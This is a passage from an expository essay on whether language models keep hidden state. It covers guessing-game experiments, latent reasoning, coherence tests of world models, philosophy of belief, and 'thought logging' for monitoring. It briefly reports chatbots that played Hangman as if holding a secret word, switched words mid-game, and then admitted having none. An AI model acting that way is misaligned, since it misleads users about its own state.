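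Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with games of this kind. In the first, the model has supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10. The researchers then ask, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If the model has fixed a number and answers honestly, the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1.

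Another game is based on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers in order, repeats them to make a row of eight, and moves some from the front to the end. It then moves the next three numbers from the front into the middle, which always makes the first and last numbers in the row match. The model sets the first number aside and eliminates others until only the last is left. It succeeds if it gives the same number for both. The table shows success rates from 150 trials.

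| Model | Sum of "yes" rates | Trick, direct answer | Trick, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 | 2.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 | 2.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.980 | 13.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.465 | 4.7% | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 | 26.0% | – |
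| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.045 | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 5.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 2.7% | 32.0% |
| o1-mini | about 0 | – | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | – | 96.7% |
| o4-mini | 0.030 | – | 36.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 | – | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | – | 100% |

(The paper prints −0.005 for o1-mini, which is impossible for a sum of rates, and 5.7% for two results of 7 out of 150.)

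Eleven of the 17 models have a sum below 0.05, so they answered "no" to nearly every number. This is strong evidence that they had not settled on one. A sum near 1 is much weaker evidence that a model had settled on a number, because a model that answered "yes" 10% of the time to every number would also have a sum of 1.

The August version of GPT-4o comes closest to having a default. It said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling much less random, the figure for 7 rose to 89.5%. But the "yes" rates summed to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the sum near 1 for numbers from 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

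The reasoning models, from o1-mini down in the table, did no better in the number game but mostly did much better in the trick. They could have done this without keeping four numbers in mind, because the instructions remain in the conversation and a model can pick four numbers at the very end, write them in its reasoning and do every step there. In the terms used for the box experiments, that is state computed on demand. Huang and colleagues likewise say that the reasoning tokens act as a scratchpad and do not show that the models can hold hidden state. A model that always answered 7 to both questions would also succeed, and 7 appears in about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini.

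Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its trials without contradicting itself, with an average of 75 questions before a contradiction.

Most of these contradictions seem to come from mistakes in a long series of comparisons, although Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the missing hidden object. In their control experiment, they told GPT-4o what the hidden object was at every step and gave it the correct rankings, but it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials.

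Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured the choice more directly. They had a model secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had chosen. The number GPT-4o gave changed in 43.4% of turns and at least once in every game, although its yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has fixed a number.

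Luo and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of zero, so sampling can't explain the changes. The model made a new choice from a longer conversation each time. Reasoning didn't reliably help. When choosing numbers, it increased the rate of change from 17.4% to 28.6% in Seed-1.6 and from 38.5% to 54.3% in DeepSeek-V3.1, and lowered it from 100% to 71.2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The last of these comparisons is less clean because the reasoning version could not run at a temperature of zero.)

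### Secrets kept in the reasoning

Common chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning after each reply, which may explain why reasoning models do so badly at these games. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a model given only the public conversation can't stay consistent with a secret while that conversation still allows more than one. Their proof takes two secrets that fit the conversation so far and a question that has a different correct answer for each. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it must respond in the same way and will be wrong for one of them.

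The proof holds only for a model that might have chosen either secret. It doesn't cover a model that always derives the word "planet" from a request to play Hangman, since that model could rebuild the word at every turn while the player still had many words to consider. No model without private storage can pick a word at random and stick to it.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four reasoning models on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked about that secret and four alternatives that also fitted the conversation. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. The table gives the percentage of 50 games passed. Under "Short notes", the software discarded the reasoning but had the model rewrite a private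 note at each turn.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning discarded | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, short notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, reasoning discarded | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness, short notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In Hangman, keeping the reasoning greatly improved every model's results. The private notes worked about as well with roughly a tenth of the text. The illness results were less consistent, partly because some models, especially Qwen3 32B, named the illness openly. Four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of the conversation, passed at most 14% of Hangman games because the secret word was never in the conversation.

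Baldelli and colleagues also tested three commercial chat products in November 2025. Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" in the first turn, according to its reasoning summary. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini's reasoning used "JUNGLE" instead, and it answered no. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also continued the game as if they had a word. When challenged, all three replied that they had no stored word.

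A reasoning model can therefore commit to a number by writing it in its reasoning, and the number remains available as long as the software keeps that text. These tests don't cover models released in 2026, but the same should hold for any model with no other private storage.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

A model can also pass a result from its last layer back to its first without writing words, so that every layer can process it again. In continuous latent reasoning, the network's final vector at one position becomes the input vector at the next, without the model choosing a token in between. *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* (2026) describes the best-known version, Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

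A vector can hold much more than a token can. Choosing one of 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, while a vector with hundreds of components might describe all three boxes at once, or several possible arrangements of them. According to the paper on the residual stream, Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at once in this way. But nothing rounds the vector to a definite state, so small errors can accumulate over many steps, and people can't check the state by reading it.

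Training is also harder with vectors, because each step has to wait for the result of the last one, as in a recurrent network. When the training text contains the correct states, a network can process all the written steps in parallel.

The paper also argues that Coconut loses facts from earlier steps because each pass overwrites the hidden states, and it proposes a persistent memory to prevent this. The recent *Learning Multi-step Reasoning via Persistent Latent State Propagation* combines explicit reasoning steps with a hidden state that persists between them. Both designs address a storage problem in latent reasoning that a chain of thought without state lines would also have. A network may have enough depth to compute the next update but lack a reliable copy of the state to update.

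### Whether the model uses the written state

A model could write a correct state and then not use it. In a short box problem, the opening description and the operations are still in the text, so the model can trace the coin's location from them. To test whether the model relies on the written state, an experimenter has to change or remove it.

Discarding the reasoning in Hangman is one such intervention, and it shows that the models depend on the text. But Baldelli and colleagues removed whole passages, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the written secret word from that of the rest of the reasoning.

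Zhang and colleagues replaced individual written states with wrong ones. Errors in earlier states hardly mattered, but when the latest state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7%. The network therefore uses the latest written state and doesn't recompute the answer from the full list of inputs.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a correct update of the wrong state from a general failure to track the state. In these groups, applying the same input to two different states never gives the same result, so a network that correctly updated a wrong state would always get the next one wrong. But 1.7% is also what a network would get by guessing among 60 states. Knowing which wrong states the network wrote next would help distinguish the two explanations.

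The result also depends on training. After Zhang and colleagues trained a network on text in which the latest state was sometimes wrong, its accuracy in such cases rose to 89.6%. They suggest that the network recovers the correct state from activations one position earlier, where it had computed that state to write it. When they blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe could no longer read the correct next state. Blocking it had little effect in a network trained on text without errors.

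In the network trained with errors, the written token and the activations behind it can therefore hold different states, and the network can rely on the activations instead of the token. The activations probably serve as a backup for only one error at a time. After a wrong token, the correct next state became readable only after the last MLP, where later positions can't attend to it, so a second wrong token in a row would leave the network without an up-to-date copy.

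These were small networks trained only on such sequences, so large language models may behave differently. To test whether a model uses the state line in the box example, an experimenter could change "C: coin" to "C: ring" before the last operation and leave the rest of the text alone. If the model then places the ring in Box A, it is using the line. With only three operations, it might still answer "coin", because it can work that out from the opening sentence. The altered line should matter more as the number of operations grows beyond what the model can combine in its layers.

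## Whether a network that recomputes state holds a model

Philosophers distinguish between what someone is thinking about and what they know without thinking about it, such as where they left their keys. This distinction is useful for networks that compute a world state only some of the time. It makes the disagreement over whether such a network has a model of its world more precise, though it doesn't settle it.

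### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls a belief occurrent while it is at the front of someone's mind, and dispositional the rest of the time. In its example, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, even though the thought seldom comes to him. On a common view, a dispositional belief is a representation stored in memory, and it becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for reasoning or planning.

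In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi further distinguished a dispositional belief from a disposition to form a belief. Suppose a woman has put her keys in the kitchen drawer and is now thinking about lunch. She still believes that the keys are in the drawer, and this belief is dispositional. She has probably never considered whether they are more than a metre from the bathtub. She would say yes at once if asked, but until then she has only a disposition to form that belief.

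Other philosophers attribute belief more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many would say that anyone who knows there are eight planets also implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. On one proposal, a person implicitly believes whatever they could swiftly derive from what they have stored. But swiftness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely work out.

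Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the first distinction to neural networks, suggesting that a network encodes occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. This works for general knowledge, such as the capital of France. But the weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't record that the fork is in Box 3 in one text. A transformer keeps that information in the key-value cache, where it can go unread for thousands of tokens. This makes it more like a memory than a current thought, even though it comes from activations.

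With that addition, the distinctions apply fairly well to the networks in earlier sections:

- A network that carried an Othello board forward would have a dispositional belief about the disc on C4 whenever nothing was reading that part of the board, and an occurrent one when it used the disc to choose a move.
- A network that rebuilds the board has an occurrent belief about C4 at every move. Before the next move arrives, it has only a disposition to form the next belief.
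- A language model that works out box contents on demand stores the link between the fork and Box 3, which is a dispositional belief in the ordinary sense. But it has only a disposition to form the belief that Box 3 now contains the fork, the pen and the lamp.

Whether the language model "already knew" the answer depends on which proposition is meant, because it held the separate facts but not the list that follows from them.

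### Requiring a stored copy

By the strictest standard, a network has a model of the board only if a persistent internal state represents the board and later processing uses it. This standard is close to representationalism, the view that believing something involves having a representation of it that plays the right role in thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation that people treat as true wherever they are relevant. A stored board could serve as a fixed point of this kind, unlike one the network has yet to compute.

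The best argument for this standard is that it distinguishes having information from being able to derive it. A student who can multiply 17 by 24 does not already believe that the answer is 408. The moves of a game determine the board just as the two numbers determine their product. If being able to derive a fact were enough to count as holding it, a network would hold every fact it could derive from its input.

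In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey makes a related criticism of the idea that networks represent things tacitly, through what they are disposed to do. Nearly every physical object has dispositions, and calling them representations doesn't help explain what the object does. A rubber ball, for example, is disposed to bounce but contains no representation of bouncing.

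This is a good reason not to count every disposition as a model. But the standard also excludes systems that most people would want to include. For example, a shop's database might store orders and payments and calculate a customer's balance each time a clerk opens the account. It stores no balances, but it would be odd to say it has no information about them. A stored balance might even be worse, because it could be out of date. A model that computes box contents on demand has the same structure, because it stores links between objects and boxes and has a rule for combining them.

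The rule itself can also carry information. In a 1986 essay on what he called inexplicit information, the philosopher Robert Cummins described a circuit-diagnosis program that tests the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it tests the capacitors, the program has the information that the power supply works, even if nothing in its memory records this, because the information is implicit in the stage it has reached. Similarly, if a network's attention heads combine phrases so that a "put" adds to a box's contents, the network could have the information that a "put" does this without storing the rule as a statement anywhere.

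It is also unclear how long a state must last to count as persistent. In Othello-GPT, the board is largely complete by the middle layers, and later layers use it to find legal moves. A rebuilt board therefore counts as persistent within one token position. Supporters of a persistence requirement could insist that the board last from one move to the next, but they would have to explain why the extra time matters. Storage alone is also not enough. In the texts about Alice and Bob, a probe could read Alice's height from Bob's tokens, but the model did not use that copy to answer questions about her.

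### Requiring only the right answers

A much more permissive standard counts a network as having a model if it reliably answers any question about the state. This standard draws on dispositionalism, the view that believing something means being disposed to act and react appropriately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves just like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. On this view, internal representations matter only because they produce the behaviour.

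By the same reasoning, whether a network carries state forward or rebuilds it would not affect whether it has a model. If two networks correctly answer every possible question about the boxes, it shouldn't matter that one stores the contents and the other works them out.

A familiar objection to the permissive standard is that a system could get its answers from a table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by memorising an enormous list of inputs and outputs. It would pass any test of its answers, but nothing in it would connect one answer to another. No real network has room for a complete table, as a defender of the permissive standard could reply, but a network can memorise many individual cases and still do well on the ones researchers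 happen to test.

Nobody can test every question, so a claim about "any question" always goes beyond the evidence. A network that handles familiar prompts but fails on reworded ones may have only learned responses to particular wordings. CodeLlama often wrongly leaves a pill out of Box 3 because the text says a different pill was removed from Box 0. Even by the permissive standard, it does not have a reliable model of the boxes. Similarly, a chatbot that claims to have thought of a number but answers "no" to every number from 1 to 10 does not have a reliable model of that number.

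### Requiring one procedure behind the answers

Under an intermediate standard, a network that recomputes state holds a model if it has a uniform procedure for producing answers, actually uses that procedure, and gives answers that agree with each other. The shop's database meets these conditions, but a lookup table or a collection of unrelated habits does not.

Chalmers provides some support for this approach, although he does not discuss recomputation. He says most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. A state represents something by the information criterion if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, and by the use criterion if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Probes test the first criterion, and edits to the activations test the second. Chalmers thinks the two kinds of evidence together make a fairly strong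 case that Othello-GPT has attitudes whose content is the state of the board. He allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so this claim is weaker than saying the network has beliefs as people do.

Neither criterion depends on how long the state lasts. A board state the network recomputes from scratch at move 20 can correlate with the real board and affect move 21 just as well as one it has kept since the opening.

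Beckmann and Queloz defend a similar conclusion against a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate simulation. Someone with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the simulation's output, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. The sceptic argues that the same is true of a board that only a probe can find. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is linearly readable, so the network has organised the information in a simple form. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, much as the squares do on the board, and that editing the network's internal board changes its moves.

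The third reply is the strongest, because the climate model has no separate jet-stream variable to edit. The second is more tentative because Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses the spatial layout. They note that probes trained on random projections of the moves also showed some of this layout.

All three replies work equally well if the network rebuilds the board at every move. Beckmann and Queloz also describe the network as maintaining and updating the board, which is more than these results show, but their case for understanding doesn't depend on that description. They mention in a footnote that attention heads sometimes have to recompute information, though they don't apply this to Othello.

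Another of Beckmann and Queloz's examples shows that recomputation can work better than storage. A one-layer network learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it started to get new sums right. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add the rotations, so it could work out each sum when needed, including sums it had never seen. Further training then removed much of the memorised information. Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding, the highest of their three levels.

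The condition of uniformity is harder to apply to larger networks. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general procedures. Othello-GPT seems to add up many rules that each cover a few squares, and also has neurons that track how far the game has progressed. It is not obvious how many such rules can still count as one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts, but think people are better than models at overriding them.

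Coherence is easier to measure than uniformity, and it may be the more useful condition. But the condition should not require perfect coherence, because people hold inconsistent beliefs too. A network that is inconsistent about one corner of the board could still have a model of the rest.

### Two tests of coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests that need only a network's predictions. Both tests assume that the world has a finite number of states and that the current state determines which continuations are possible.

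The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state. The network should accept exactly the same continuations after both. In the box example, moving everything from Box B to the empty Box C and back leaves the state unchanged, so the network should treat the text as if neither move had happened. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are possible after one sequence but not the other, and the network should accept each of these only after the sequence that allows it.

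These tests look further ahead than the usual check of whether the next prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues show why this matters with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when that column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Perfect next-token prediction would imply a perfect model of the game, but a network could predict almost perfectly with a poor one.

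In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and linear probes on their last layers identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

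The coherence tests gave much lower scores. The table also includes two of the original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other, the Othello-GPT of earlier sections, on random legal games. Precision is the share of real differences among those a network draws between two states, and recall is the share of all real differences that it draws.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
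|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Manhattan, varying traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The evidence from earlier sections suggests that Othello-GPT rebuilds much of the board from the moves at each token position. Even so, it almost always accepts the same continuations after two different games that reach the same board. A network can therefore give coherent answers without carrying a single copy of the state from move to move.

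The championship network is a problem for one of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. They point out that its choice of move depends on squares all over the board, while the network trained on random games relies mainly on the squares that make the move legal. They take this broader dependence as a sign that a network grasps the board as a system. But the championship network is the one that fails the compression test completely. Using more of the board may help it imitate expert play without giving it a coherent model of the rules.

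Some of the low scores are weaker evidence against a world model than they appear. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives every step a probability above 1%. Training on shortest routes can push a legal turn in the wrong direction below that threshold, and training on expert games can do the same to a terrible move. Low recall may therefore mean that the network has learned that these steps are unlikely, rather than that it represents them as illegal.

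The compression test is also strict. A pair of sequences fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one sequence but not the other. If continuations averaged 50 turns, independent errors on about one turn in 2,000 would fail half of the pairs. The network trained on random walks scored 100% when tested only one turn ahead, and 50% in the full test.

Two further experiments suggest that strictness isn't the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each network's directions. Even the map from the random-walk network contained streets with impossible orientations and links that would have to pass over other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

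The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. This test uses each network's top prediction, so the 1% threshold doesn't affect it. With a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. The championship Othello network's share of valid games fell from 100% to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves, and to 5% when they replaced 10%. The share for the Othello network trained on random games stayed at 96% or above at every rate tested.

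The random-walk network is an exception. It failed the compression test for half of the states, yet 97% of its routes were still valid when random detours replaced half of its turns. In these experiments, telling states apart was a better guide to robustness than recognising the same state after different histories.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 21% on compression. This means that for most pairs of clue lists that left the same arrangements open, it gave inconsistent verdicts on at least one further clue. The highest compression score in the results table is 53%, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), although the text says that no model exceeded 40%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. They still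 show that a model can solve every complete puzzle and be inconsistent about the steps towards a solution.

### One copy to edit, or many sources

Two researchers could agree on every result so far, expect the same outcome from every further experiment, and still disagree about whether Othello-GPT "has a model". They would then disagree only about what "model" means. But claiming that the network *stores* a model implies that there is a single copy to edit, which an experiment could test.

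Suppose an experimenter wants to put the coin back in Box B after the first operation in the three-box example. If the network carries its state forward, one edit to the stored copy is enough. The remaining operations then put the stamp in Box B with the coin and move nothing out of Box C. Box A ends up with only the key, and the network's answers about all three boxes are consistent with each other.

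A network that works out a box's contents only when asked has no list of contents to edit at that point. The experimenter could wait for the question about Box A and suppress the word "coin" in the answer. But if a separate copy of the text ends with a question about Box B, the network will still name only the stamp, so its answers won't place the coin in any box. To get consistent answers, the experimenter has to change the information they all depend on, such as the record of the first operation.

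In Othello, a board that the network recomputes at each position is even harder to edit by changing the moves it is computed from. The colour of the disc on C4 can depend on many moves, and changing any of them would usually affect other squares too. The alternative is to edit C4 again at every later position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between maps and sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis. Changing the sentence "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" changes no other sentence unless someone works out the consequences.

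Edits to general knowledge in language models seem to fall somewhere in between. Chalmers discusses an experiment that changed the weights of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit had some of the right consequences, since the model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the model did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed one way of retrieving the fact but not another.

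The difference also matters for monitoring a network. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a network's attitudes over time, including its goals and its judgements about the world. Because the full list could be infinite, he suggests that a log might cover only occurrent attitudes. For Othello-GPT, such a log could show the board after every move. For a model that works out box contents only when asked, it would show no up-to-date contents until the question arrived, and then the contents of one box. To learn the contents of the other boxes, a researcher would have to ask about each one in a separate copy of the text.

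Those separate answers would be informative when the model makes a mistake. If it stores one copy of the state and misses the coin's last move, it should answer that the coin is still in Box C and not in Box A. If it derives each answer separately, it could place the coin in both boxes or in neither. Such contradictions would count against a single stored copy, unless the model had misread a correct one. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence for a single copy, since a network that recomputes the state can also give them.
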